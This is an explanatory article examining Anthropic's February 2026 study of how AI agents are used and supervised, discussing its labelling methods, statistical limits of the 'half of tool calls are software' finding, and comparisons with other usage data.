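# Anthropic's February 2026 study of how AI agents are used and supervised

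## What did Anthropic measure, and how?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examines what people use AI agents for and how closely they supervise them. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, published it on 18 February 2026 with twenty authors, listing Miles McCain and Thomas Millar first. It had three main findings. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions Claude took in products built by Anthropic's customers. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the longest stretches of unattended work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than users interrupted it.

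The study's main attraction is its data on real use, which almost nobody sees except the companies that run AI models. Claude, not Anthropic's staff, read the million or so actions behind the first finding, and that determines much of what the study can and cannot show.

### Agents, tool calls and turns

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic chose one it could apply to its own records, defining an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages to other agents. A tool is a function that a developer makes available to the model, such as "open this file" or "look up this customer". The model writes a request to use a tool, known as a tool call. The surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to select its next step. The definition is broad enough to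 include both a shop's chatbot that can look up one order and a system that spends an hour writing a compiler.

A small repair job shows how the study's units fit together. The owner of an online shop opens Claude Code in the shop's program folder and types that the checkout total is wrong whenever a customer enters a discount code. Claude makes five tool calls. First, it searches the files for "discount" and gets back three file names. Second, it opens the most likely file. Third, it runs the shop's automatic tests, and one fails. Fourth, it edits a line so that the program subtracts the discount before adding tax. Fifth, it runs the tests again, and they pass. Claude then writes two sentences about the change and stops.

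Everything from the search to that stop is one turn. In the study, a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Suppose the owner now wants customers to be able to use two codes on one order. Claude opens another file and asks whether to add the discounts together or apply only the larger one, which ends the second turn. The owner answers and Claude begins to edit, but the owner sees it changing the wrong page and interrupts it, which ends the third turn. Together, the three turns form a session, which is one continuous piece of work with the agent. By default, Claude Code also asks the user to approve each action before taking it, but users can turn on auto-approve to let Claude act without asking.

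Real sessions have roughly this shape but are busier. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's June follow-up covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that a typical session has about four turns. Each user message sets off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. In *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of recorded coding-agent work, 70% of Claude's tool calls took less than a second, and together they made up under 1% of total tool running time. The 4.9% of calls that lasted more than a minute made up 92% of it. Counting tool calls and measuring elapsed time can therefore lead to quite different descriptions of the same work. The February study counts calls to describe what agents do across Anthropic's customers, and measures minutes to describe how long Claude Code works alone.

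Anthropic reports turn lengths as percentiles. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled to over 45 minutes. The headline about unattended work therefore describes very unusual turns.

### Two sources of data

Customers' products reach Claude through Anthropic's public API, the interface outside developers use to send requests to the model. This traffic comes from thousands of customers and includes requests from agents used in customer service, finance and sales as well as programming. The data is limited because Anthropic sees the requests but very little of the systems that send them.

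If the shop owner had used another company's coding tool built on Claude, the five calls in the repair would have reached Anthropic as separate requests. Each request includes the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the conversation up to that point, so Anthropic can see what led up to the edit. But Anthropic has "no reliable way" to link independent requests into sessions, so it drew a random sample of 998,481 single tool calls and analysed them one at a time. The sample cannot show how long an agent ran, how many steps the job took, how it ended, or what the customer's software did with the result. For example, an agent that appears to issue refunds by itself may be placing each one in a queue for a clerk.

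In Claude Code, by contrast, Anthropic can link requests and follow a piece of work from the first message to the last, including when a person stepped in, because it built the product. This gives it a detailed view of one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software engineering. The Claude Code figures also cover only interactive use, in which a person trades messages with the agent. Anthropic applied the same restriction in its June follow-up, where it described the non-interactive use it left out as a substantial share of activity.

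The study has no single sample. Its main measurements draw on these data:

| Measurement | Source | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Field of work, risk and autonomy of actions | Public API | 998,481 random tool calls |
| Length of turns | Claude Code | All interactive use |
| Auto-approval and interruptions, by user's experience | Claude Code | All interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025 |
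| Claude's questions against users' interruptions, by complexity of the task | Claude Code | 500,000 sessions |
| Reasons for stopping | Claude Code | 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns |

Anthropic argues that the two sources together answer questions that neither could answer alone. That is fair if it means that the API data offer breadth and the Claude Code data offer depth, but a result from one source doesn't necessarily apply to the other. For example, the Claude Code data can't show how long a customer-service agent works unattended, and neither can the API data, because they contain no sessions to time. Anthropic acknowledges much of this in its list of limitations, where it warns that many of its strongest findings come from Claude Code and may not hold for other products or kinds of work.

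Anthropic uses "autonomy" informally to mean the degree to which an agent operates without human direction and oversight, but measures it differently in the two halves of the study. For Claude Code, it uses the length of a turn, which it calls an imperfect proxy because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and so looks less autonomous. For API calls, it uses a score from 1 to 10 that Claude assigns after reading the call. An action can score high even if it takes only ten seconds, and a forty-minute turn could in principle score low if the user had spelled out every step in advance.

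### How Claude labelled the data

Anthropic measured some things directly, such as how much time a turn took. It used Claude for questions that call for judgement, such as whether a tool call belongs to finance or software engineering, how complex the underlying goal is, how much harm the action could do, and whether a person seems to be taking part.

The method comes from a system that *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced for studying ordinary chats with Claude, and that Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. It starts with a fixed set of questions, which *Clio* calls facets. Claude reads one item together with its context and answers each question about it. For the edit that fixed the shop's discount, the context would be the system prompt, the owner's complaint, the search results, the contents of the file and the failed test. From these Claude might answer that the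 field is software engineering, that the goal is simple and that a mistaken edit would do little harm.

The system counts the answers Claude picked from a list and groups the descriptions it wrote freely by meaning. To group them, it converts each description into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts the embeddings with k-means, a standard algorithm that places a chosen number of centres (which can be many thousands) among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. Claude reads a sample of the descriptions in each group, or cluster, and writes a name and a summary for it.

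In the February study, Anthropic grouped similar API actions into clusters and computed each cluster's mean risk and autonomy scores. Claude assigned the scores using its general judgement, without a written definition of what separates a 4 from a 5, so that it could account for unforeseen circumstances. Anthropic therefore advises readers to use the scores to compare actions and not to read much into any single value. Claude also produced the reasons for stops and interruptions in Claude Code by reading each event and the surrounding session. Staff then merged some closely related clusters and edited their names.

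Before anyone sees the results, the system discards every cluster that contains too few tool calls or comes from too few customers. This protects privacy, since a cluster from a single company could expose that company's business. It also removes rare uses from the results. If a single laboratory ran an unusual and dangerous agent, its cluster would not appear in the study, however many calls the agent made. Tamkin and colleagues noted in 2024 that the method is not useful for finding rare patterns, including ones with serious consequences.

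Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (August 2026) describes the weaknesses of these clusters. It accompanied a pilot in which outside researchers received results from the same system. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a difference in size between two clusters may be due to chance. Claude tends to describe behaviour in strong terms, so a cluster of ordinary help with legal questions can be named "uncredentialed legal advice". Claude will also find a problem in every conversation if the question requires one. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories rather than free clusters to estimate how common something is.

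By that standard, the software share comes from the more reliable part of the method. It appears to be a count over fixed categories, and Anthropic gave Claude options such as "other" and "not inferable" on every dimension so that it didn't have to guess when a call contained too little information. The named clusters of risky actions and the ranked lists of reasons for stopping are weaker evidence, more useful for learning what kinds of things happen than how often they happen.

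### What Anthropic could check

A reader would like to know how often Claude's labels are right. The obvious test is to have people label a few thousand of the same tool calls and compare. Anthropic could not do this with its customers' data, because its privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying records. That restriction is part of the design of the system, which gives researchers counts and cluster descriptions and never the conversations. (A small number of authorised safety staff can trace suspicious activity back to accounts, but research runs do not give that access.)

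Anthropic validated the labels against internal data "where possible". The details are in a PDF appendix, along with the full prompts and the precise definitions of its categories. The main text reports one result. In a manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a tool call as having no human involved, but it sometimes labelled a call as having a human involved when there was none. Errors in such labels can therefore lean toward overstating human involvement.

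Older evidence supports the method as a whole, but it comes from sorting chats by topic. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew in advance and used Clio to categorise them. It put 94% in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. In a separate manual check, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster. Tool calls differ from chats in being full of file contents and program output, and the results in the 2024 paper excluded API customers. Anthropic also says in its August guidance that nobody should cite the published accuracy figures in support of labels that judge a model's behaviour, since the 2024 validation did not cover such labels. Sorting calls by field of work is fairly close to what Tamkin and colleagues tested, but scoring a call's autonomy is not.

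The most convincing check of Claude's labels came later, in a June 2026 follow-up on Claude Code. Anthropic compared the labels with telemetry, which the product records automatically and independently of Claude's reading of the transcripts. In more than 90% of the sessions that Claude had labelled as creating or modifying code, the telemetry showed added or deleted lines of code. This comparison can reveal sessions that Claude wrongly counted as code changes, but it is less useful for finding those that Claude missed. Anthropic cannot repeat the check for the API because it has no comparable record of what happened after a call. In the February study, for example, it could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered ever took place.

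Human labels may not be a perfect standard either. According to the June follow-up, Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably. A person who skims forty minutes of file edits could easily label them less accurately than the model.

### What the confidence intervals cover

Below its chart of the fields in which agents work, Anthropic states that the 95% confidence interval is below 0.5% for every category. This is a narrower claim than saying that the software share is accurate to within half a percentage point.

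A confidence interval of this kind accounts for sampling error. Anthropic looked at 998,481 calls out of a much larger number, and a different random sample would have given a slightly different share. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* items, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at one half and *n* at 998,481, the margin is about ±0.1 percentage points. Sampling error therefore has almost no effect on the result as a description of the calls from which Anthropic drew its sample. The study covers only late 2025 and early 2026, so the margin doesn't apply to other months.

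Labelling error works differently. Call the true software share *t*. Let *r* be the proportion of software calls that Claude recognises as software, and *f* the proportion of other calls that it wrongly labels as software. The share that comes out of the analysis is then

measured share = *r* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*).

The sample size does not appear in this equation, so collecting ten times as many calls would not reduce this error. Some invented error rates show how large it could be. If Claude correctly labelled 98% of software calls but also labelled 10% of the other calls as software, a true share of 45.5% would be measured as 50%. If it caught only 90% of software calls and mislabelled 2% of the others, a true share of 54.5% would be measured as 50%. Either gap is about 45 times the sampling margin. The errors can also cancel. If the true share were exactly half, and Claude missed 5%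 of software calls and wrongly added 5% of the others, the result would still be 50%.

The finding that software makes up roughly half of tool calls is fairly robust, because only a very poor labeller would turn a true quarter into a half. Estimates for small categories are more fragile. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which deals with AI labels on an online platform, explains that wrongly added items matter most for rare categories, because their effect grows with the false-positive rate *f* divided by the true share. If a field really accounted for 2% of calls, and Claude recognised 95% of them but wrongly added 2% of all other calls, the measured share would be 3.9%, nearly double the true one. No field outside software engineering exceeds a few percentage points in Anthropic's data, so the order and relative size of these fields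 deserve less trust than the chart's tiny intervals suggest.

Statisticians can correct this bias if they know the two error rates. Solving the equation for the true share gives *t* = (measured share − *f*)/(*r* − *f*), known as the Rogan–Gladen correction. It is hard, however, to get error rates that apply to the traffic being measured. Rates from a conveniently available test set, such as Anthropic's internal data, can mislead when hard cases are more common in the real data than in the test set. Anthropic's staff presumably give Claude different work than a retailer or a hospital does.

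Other corrections don't assume that error rates carry over. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of AI labelling in research, compares several methods that combine a large set of AI labels with a smaller set of human ones. One method gives valid confidence intervals even when the AI labels are badly biased, provided only that the researchers know each item's probability of being chosen for human labelling and that this probability is never zero. Under the privacy rules, it is zero for the tool calls of Anthropic's customers. Some human labelling would be possible if a group of customers agreed to let people read their traffic, but these customers may well use agents differently from those who refuse.

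## What does "half of tool calls" count?

Anthropic sorted the 998,481 tool calls in its API sample by field of work. Software engineering made up "nearly 50%", by far the largest share. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent.

The study's text gives no figure more exact than that, but two commentators took numbers from the chart. One is the technology investor Garry Tan, in *Half the AI Agent Market Is One Category*. The other is SaaStr, in *AI Agents in Sales and Finance Aren't Behind*, an article for people who run business-software companies. Both put software engineering at 49.7% and law at 0.9%. They presumably copied labels printed on the chart, since two people judging bars by eye would be unlikely to agree to a tenth of a percentage point, so the 49.7% is probably right. In the table below, the figures for sales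 and finance come from SaaStr alone, and those for education and healthcare from Tan alone.

| Field | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | 49.7% |
| Sales and customer records | 4.3% |
| Finance | 4.0% |
| Education | 1.8% |
| Healthcare | 1% |
| Law | 0.9% |
| Business intelligence, customer service, e-commerce | At most a few percentage points each |

The six exact figures add up to 61.7%, leaving more than a third of calls for everything else. Tan counts sixteen fields besides software, so they average about 3% each. He writes that none of the sixteen is above 9%, and elsewhere that healthcare, law, finance and a dozen more are each under 5%. Both can be true if a single field lies between 5% and 9%. In that case, "a few percentage points" fits the five fields Anthropic names but not quite every field on the chart.

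"Software engineering" here probably describes the work rather than the employer. Claude labels each call from its context, so when a bank's programmer uses an agent to repair the payment system, Claude would most naturally label the call software engineering, and it wouldn't count toward finance. The discount-code repair would also count as software engineering, even though the customer is a shop. The finance and e-commerce bars may therefore leave out much of what banks and shops do with agents.

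### Calls and deployments

The repair took five tool calls, so it had five chances to enter Anthropic's sample, while a chatbot that looks up an order with one call has only one.

Suppose Anthropic's customers have 100 agents in use. Twenty are coding agents that make 40 tool calls each, or 800 in total. The other 80 do work such as answering customers and sorting invoices, and make 10 calls each, which is also 800. Coding would then make up about half of a random sample of calls, but only about a fifth of a random sample of agents.

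More generally, let *p* be the share of deployments that do coding, and let *k* be the number of calls a coding deployment makes for each call made by another deployment. Then

coding's share of calls = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

When that share is one half, *p* equals 1/(1 + *k*). If coding deployments make twice as many calls as others, they are a third of deployments. If they make nine times as many, they are a tenth, and if they make only half as many, they are two thirds. Anthropic doesn't publish *k*, so nobody outside the company can convert its figure into a share of deployments. It does list as a limitation that the sample overrepresents deployments with many calls in a row, and gives repeated file edits in software work as the example, which suggests that coding makes up less than half of deployments.

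*Agents for Everyone* (2026) describes a workshop where people who maintain biological databases used Claude Code for their own work. Their 153 sessions included 5,816 tool calls, or about 38 per session. Anthropic's June figures for Claude Code, about four turns a session and ten actions a message, imply roughly 40. So biology done in Claude Code may need about as many calls as programming does. One workshop is weak evidence, but it suggests that *k* depends heavily on the kind of product. An agent that can search files and run commands makes dozens of calls on almost any subject, while a bot with a single look-up tool makes one or two.

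A deployment's total also depends on its popularity, because the total is calls per session multiplied by the number of sessions. A retailer's bot that serves 100,000 shoppers with two calls each makes 200,000 calls, while a coding agent used for 1,000 sessions of 40 calls makes 40,000. Anthropic reports that its sample covers thousands of customers but doesn't report how the calls are divided among them, so a few very large coding products could account for most of the software calls.

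The same work can produce a different number of tool calls depending on how the software divides it. Anthropic (2026) explains in its Economic Index report *Learning curves* that Claude Code splits coding work into small API calls, which Anthropic's classifier then labels as separate tasks. A developer who merged "search the files" and "open the best match" into one tool would cut the discount repair from five calls to four. Failed attempts also count, so a coding agent that needs six tries to pass a test adds more to the software share than one that passes on the first try. The workshop's researchers identified failures by the agent in 75 of the 153 sessions.

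A chart of people, hours or money would look different again. One programmer can set off hundreds of calls in a day, while an order-lookup bot may serve hundreds of people with the same number. A chart of hours would mostly reflect the few long calls that took up most of the running time in *TraceLab*. Anthropic charges API customers by the amount of text the model processes, at higher rates for its Opus models. *Learning curves* found that API customers choose Opus more often for better-paid kinds of work, by 2.8 percentage points for every extra $10 of hourly wage. Programming is well paid, so software could account for more than half of what customers spend even if it accounts for well under half of deployments. The unit matters in other data too. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a census for the UK AI Security Institute, found that software made up 67% of published agent tools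 but 90% of downloads.

### Which customers does the chart cover?

It is unclear from the main text of the February study whether its API sample includes calls made by Claude Code. The study treats the two as separate sources, and Anthropic can link requests into sessions only for Claude Code. Both points suggest that the sample leaves Claude Code out. But the API traffic that Anthropic sampled from 5–12 February 2026 for *Learning curves* did include Claude Code, which had grown into a large share of that sample. In its next Economic Index report, in June, Anthropic (2026) treated Claude Code and the API as separate categories, so its use of "API" varies.

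Claude Code's share of the February sample could change the result a lot. In its June study of Claude Code, Anthropic classified 56% of sessions as writing, fixing or testing code, 17% as operating software, 14% as planning or exploring, and 13% as producing analysis or prose. If nine in ten Claude Code calls are software work, and Claude Code supplied a fraction *c* of the February sample, the software share among all other calls would be (0.5 − 0.9*c*)/(1 − *c*). That is 40% if *c* is 20%, and 23% if *c* is 40%. In the second case, most of the software calls in the headline figure would come from Anthropic's own product.

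Some customers may also be missing because they buy Claude through cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud Vertex. *Learning curves* excludes that traffic from what it calls the first-party API. If "public API" means the same thing in the February study, the chart doesn't include a hospital that uses Claude through its existing cloud supplier. Large, regulated organisations seem more likely than start-ups to buy software this way, though neither report provides data on it.

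The study covers only Anthropic's models, and Anthropic warns that agents built on other models may show different patterns of adoption. Suppose Anthropic's customers made a third of the world's agent calls (an invented figure). The software half of those calls would be about 17% of the world total. The other two thirds of the world's calls could be all software or none, so Anthropic's figure alone would allow a worldwide software share anywhere from 17% to 83%. Neither extreme is likely, but there is some reason to think Anthropic's customers lean towards code, since Anthropic sells a coding agent, and developers who program with Claude may also choose it for the coding products they build.

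### Why software came first

Anthropic's explanation is that software is easy to check. People can run code to see whether it works, compare the new version with the old, and review the change before they release it. In the discount repair, a test failed before Claude's edit and passed afterwards, so the shop owner, who couldn't read the code, had some reason to trust the change. If the owner then asked an agent to draft a clause limiting the shop's liability for faulty goods, no program could test it. A lawyer would have to read the clause, which takes much the same knowledge as writing it, and a mistake might surface only in a dispute years later.

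Anthropic therefore calls it an open question, in a footnote, whether other fields will follow the same curve. Checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort, which could slow the growth of trust. Anthropic is more confident in the main text, where it takes the chart as a sign that other industries are beginning to experiment with agents, and expects riskier and more autonomous uses to become more common as they do. But the chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether agent use in a field at 1% is starting to grow or has been stuck there for a year.

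*Learning curves* does compare periods, and its evidence is mixed. Between November 2025 and February 2026, two kinds of automated work at least doubled their share of API traffic: sales outreach, such as researching possible customers and drafting emails to them, and trading and market monitoring. But Anthropic found these by searching for tasks whose share had at least doubled, so they are weak evidence about non-software work as a whole. The share of API traffic from computer and mathematical tasks had also risen, by 14% since August 2025.

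SaaStr adds access to data as a second cause. A coding agent finds nearly everything it needs in the project folder. A sales agent needs customer records, emails, call recordings, and knowledge that only colleagues have. SaaStr argues that customer support took off early for the same reasons as software: the problem arrives as a ticket, the answers are in a help database, and everyone can see when the case is closed.

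Customer support is a good test of this theory, and the chart offers little evidence for it. If data access and quick feedback were enough, support should have a large share of calls, but it has a few percent at most. The theory may still be right, because an agent might resolve a ticket in one or two calls, which would keep support's share small even if many companies used agents for it. Another explanation, which SaaStr partly accepts, is that programmers adopt new technology early. They also build the agents, so they probably started with their own work. Anthropic doesn't try to separate these causes in the study, and its data wouldn't allow it.

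### Do agents "barely exist" elsewhere?

Press accounts often turned the share of calls into a claim about something the February study didn't measure. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports the finding correctly in its text, but its headline goes much further. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* says that developers use Claude far more than people in customer service, sales or finance do, which is a claim about users. SaaStr begins with half of tool calls and ends with half of "AI agent deployments". Tan's title refers to half the market, which would normally mean money.

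About half of the sampled calls, some 500,000, fell outside software engineering, so "barely exist anywhere else" is wrong as a statement about calls. Some of those 500,000 may be calls that Claude couldn't place in any field. But even law, with 0.9% of the sample, accounts for about 9,000 calls, and Anthropic drew the sample from a much larger total that it doesn't disclose.

The headline is fairer if it means that no other single field comes close to software's share. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 4% of US employment, according to Anthropic's June report. If those workers accounted for half of all calls and the other 96% of workers for the rest, computing would have 24 times as many calls per worker as the rest of the workforce. The comparison is crude because Anthropic's customers are spread around the world and many calls serve shoppers or run with no worker present. But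 the lead is large enough that dividing it by four, the ratio in the invented example, would still leave computing with six times as many calls per worker.

Healthcare's 1% is a share of all agent calls, so it depends on how much programmers use agents as well as how much hospitals do. If software calls doubled and nothing else changed, healthcare's share would drop to about 0.7%. Measuring how far agents have spread within healthcare would require a different count, such as the share of hospitals that use them.

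The best evidence against the headline comes from another Anthropic product. Claude Cowork, launched in January 2026, gives people who don't program the abilities of Claude Code through a chat window. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) covers 1.2 million sessions from more than 600,000 organisations between 11 and 31 May. Business operations, such as combining updates into a report or reconciling spreadsheets, made up 33.4% of sessions, and writing and other content made up 16.4%. Software development made up 8.7% and running software systems another 7%, a total of just under 16%.

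Some of that contrast arises because Anthropic designed Cowork for office work and programmers already had Claude Code. The figures also date from three months after the February study, and agents may have spread further by then. Anthropic capped the number of sessions it collected per hour, so the data give shares but not volumes and can't show whether Cowork's office work outweighs the coding on the API. They do show that by May a great many organisations were using agents for work other than software. Law was a small category in Cowork too, at 1.3%, but that is still about 15,600 sampled sessions in three weeks.

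## Do other data show the same concentration in software?

Software is the largest category in most other data on AI agents too, but its share ranges from about a sixth to nine tenths. The sources cover different products and variously count tools, downloads, requests, text or people.

### A census of published tools

Stein's census for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, uses public data instead of a company's private records. Stein counted tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers publish these tools in small programs called MCP servers. For example, a server for the online shop's order system might offer one tool to look up an order and another to issue a refund.

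Stein collected 73,338 possible servers, mostly from the code-sharing site GitHub and the rest from a directory called Smithery. After removing duplicates and projects that no GitHub user had starred, Stein had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check that each remaining entry was a real server with clearly defined tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024, when the protocol came out, and February 2026.

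The same model then sorted the tools using O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their 18,796 tasks. For each tool it chose one of twelve broad fields, then a narrower group within that field, then a single task. Because the data are public, people could check the labels, which Anthropic's privacy rules had prevented for its customers' tool calls. Fourteen machine-learning graduates each labelled 100 servers or tools without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with it on the broad field 78% of the time for servers and 74% for tools. They didn't agree very well with one another either. Their Fleiss' kappa for servers was only 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The finer labels were even less reliable, so Stein used the broad fields.

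Software and other information technology (IT) made up 67% of the tools. Business management, finance and customer service together came second with 18%, and scientific research third with 5%. Servers that mainly offered software and IT tools had an even larger share of downloads, at 90%, compared with 5% for business and 3% for science.

Neither figure measures how often agents use the tools, because every published tool counts equally, even if nobody has run it. Publishing has also become easy, because a developer can have a coding agent write the server. Stein found signs of AI help in 6% of servers created in January 2025 and 62% of those created in February 2026. Over the same thirteen months, the number of tools grew from about 5,000 to 177,000, and some of that growth must reflect programming becoming easier.

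Downloads are a closer measure of use, but they count installations. A programmer who installs a tool once and uses it a thousand times adds one download, while an automated system that sets up a fresh virtual machine for every job may add one each time, even if the agent never calls the tool. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records, all from NPM and PyPI, two registries that programmers use to install code. The records leave out servers that run remotely and the ready-made connectors in chat products such as Claude.ai, through which an office worker would most likely get a tool. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

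Smithery records uses, and Stein compared its counts for January to August 2025 with the downloads. IT's share of uses is 80% in the paper's text, but 65% or 75% in an appendix table, depending on the counting method. All three figures are below 90%, so downloads probably overstate software's lead. Thirteen servers accounted for 79% of the NPM downloads, so mislabeling one or two of them could noticeably change the download result.

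General-purpose tools are harder to assign to a field. An agent can use the same browser tool to test a website or to order office supplies, and Stein acknowledges that the method can't track what agents do with such tools. They grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. If the model classified many of them as IT, which seems likely, the 90% includes a good deal of work in other fields.

### Tools that act and tools that pay

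Stein also divided the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools rose from 27% of use to 65% over the sixteen months, mainly because of tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. (Stein's summary on the institute's website has 24% as the starting point.)

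"Use" again means downloads, and Stein counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a browser server has fifteen tools for clicking and typing and five for reading pages, each installation adds fifteen uses of action tools and five of perception tools, even if the agent only ever reads. The rise is good evidence that developers increasingly equip agents to act, but it doesn't measure the share of agents' activity that is action.

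The number of servers able to make payments grew about as fast as the number of published tools of all kinds. Stein's summary gives 46 payment servers in January 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later. The full paper gives 47 for January 2025 and 1,578 for February 2026, about 34 times as many, while published tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period. The comparison is rough because it sets servers against tools, but it gives no sign that payments were gaining on other uses. Payment servers made up about 8% of all servers by the end, and these counts don't show whether any agent had spent money with them.

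### Requests, conversations and tokens

The Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on what people do with Claude, counts requests that reached a model. It also uses O\*NET tasks, grouped by the occupation that normally performs them. The group closest to software is "computer and mathematical", and most of its tasks involve coding. Anthropic found that in November 2025 this group made up 46% of API records, up from 44% in August, and 34% of conversations on the chat site Claude.ai. One task, correcting errors in software, accounted for a tenth of API records. Office and administrative work had grown by three percentage points to 13%.

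In a comparison of earlier studies, Stein lists the API share for the same month as 51.7%. Stein probably left out records that Claude couldn't match to an occupation, which raises all the remaining shares. The share for office work is higher by a similar proportion, at 15.1% instead of 13%, which fits that explanation.

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) repeated the measurement for a week in February and found that computing tasks made up 35% of chats. For the API, the main text reports only a 14% rise since August, which would lift the share from 44% to about 50%. That is almost the same as the 49.7% in the study of agent autonomy, but the match is weaker confirmation than it looks because both figures come from Anthropic's own traffic and were labelled by Claude. The 14% may also be imprecise, because the same passage reports an 18% fall for chat since August, which is inconsistent with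 the 35%. Even from 40%, the highest chat share Anthropic had reported (in March 2025), an 18% fall would leave only 33%.

In the June edition of the Index, Anthropic began classifying conversations by output, the main thing Claude produced. Code and technical work made up about a sixth of outputs in chat and Cowork, about as much as explanations (17%) or documents and reports (15%). A programmer who asks why a test fails may get an explanation and no code, so a conversation can count as computing when classified by task but not when classified by output. Coding had also been moving from the chat site to Claude Code, which this measure excludes.

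OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2025) covers a marketplace through which developers send requests to models from many companies. It measures use in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Programming grew from 11% of tokens in May 2025 to around 50% in November, so the concentration in software is not unique to Anthropic's customers.

Half of tokens is not the same finding as half of tool calls, however. If each step adds one unit of text to the conversation, which every request repeats in full, a job with *n* requests makes the model read

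1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 units.

A coding job with 40 requests then takes 820 units, and an order lookup with two takes 3. The coding job has 20 times as many requests but about 273 times as many tokens. Real systems shorten old material, so the true ratio is likely to be smaller, but counting tokens still gives long coding sessions more weight than counting calls does. However, much of OpenRouter's traffic doesn't come from agents, which lowers coding's share of the total. Stein cites OpenRouter's estimate that tool calling reached only about 15% of tokens by late 2025, and role-play, which is mostly chat, took up 17%. Coding's share of agents' tokens alone could be well above half.

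### People and deployments

Counting people avoids this problem, since each person counts once. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) counted users of Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code. An automated classifier labelled each request as software development, other work or personal use, and each user received their most frequent label over 30 days. In a test on a small sample of OpenAI's staff, this method classed more than 90% of engineers as developers and more than 90% of sales employees as general knowledge workers.

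In June 2026, developers made up about 68% of Codex users at organisations and 59% of those with personal accounts, based on adding up the detailed categories. Both shares are higher than software's share of Anthropic's API calls, which is half, even though heavy Codex users count the same as light ones. This is probably because OpenAI designed Codex for programming, while companies use the API to build products of every kind.

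An agent with more general uses attracts a wider range of users. Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has an agent that can read pages and carry out tasks such as booking flights. Stein reports that productivity and learning tasks dominated in a 2025 study of Comet users by Yang and colleagues. People also used it for shopping, media, career and travel tasks, according to Johnston and colleagues. When Stein grouped the study's results by occupation, computing accounted for 30.4% of queries and 28.8% of users. The breakdowns by task and by occupation are compatible, because a programmer who has the agent summarise a manual is doing a learning task in a computing job. The two percentages are close, so it hardly matters in a browser whether one counts queries or users. People with computing tasks apparently send only slightly more queries there than anyone else.

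Counts of deployments differ most from the study's finding that agent use is concentrated in software. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in use, and interviewed 20 deployment teams. Stein lists the fields these agents served, based on 69 answers: technology 48%, finance and banking 44%, corporate services 42%, and legal compliance 17%. The shares add up to more than 100%, so one answer could cover several fields.

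In the February study, software had 49.7% of tool calls and finance had 4%, but in this survey technology and finance are nearly level. With 69 answers, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, too wide to establish which field leads, and "technology" may include far more than writing software. But a sample this small would still show a gap as large as the one in Anthropic's chart. The simplest explanation is that the survey counts a bank's agent once, however few calls it makes. Stein adds that 68% of the deployers limited their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person steps in. Such agents would contribute little to a sample of tool calls.

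### Has use spread since February?

The best evidence of change over time comes from Anthropic's June report on Claude Code, which covers about 400,000 sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude assigned each session to one of nine kinds of work: building something new, fixing something broken, testing code, directing other agents, operating software, understanding an existing system, planning a change, analysing data, or writing documents and presentations.

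Over seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing software fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software (including installing, configuring and monitoring it) rose from 14% to 21%. Data analysis and writing together rose from about 10% to 20%.

Much of this is a change within software work. If everything except data analysis and writing counts as software, its share dropped from about 90% to about 80%, so Claude Code was still mainly a software tool in April. The share of sessions spent fixing code may also have fallen for reasons that have little to do with new uses. Better models could make fewer errors, or fix them in the same session. The number of sessions spent fixing code may not have fallen at all. It would have stayed the same if total sessions grew by 74% over the period, and risen if they grew by more, but the report doesn't give that growth rate.

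Its findings on occupations may be more informative. Claude inferred the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions, using clues such as file names, vocabulary and the documents people mentioned. Anthropic told it not to treat coding itself as a sign of a coding job, so a lawyer who writes a script to find missing clauses in contracts would count under law, even though the work is software.

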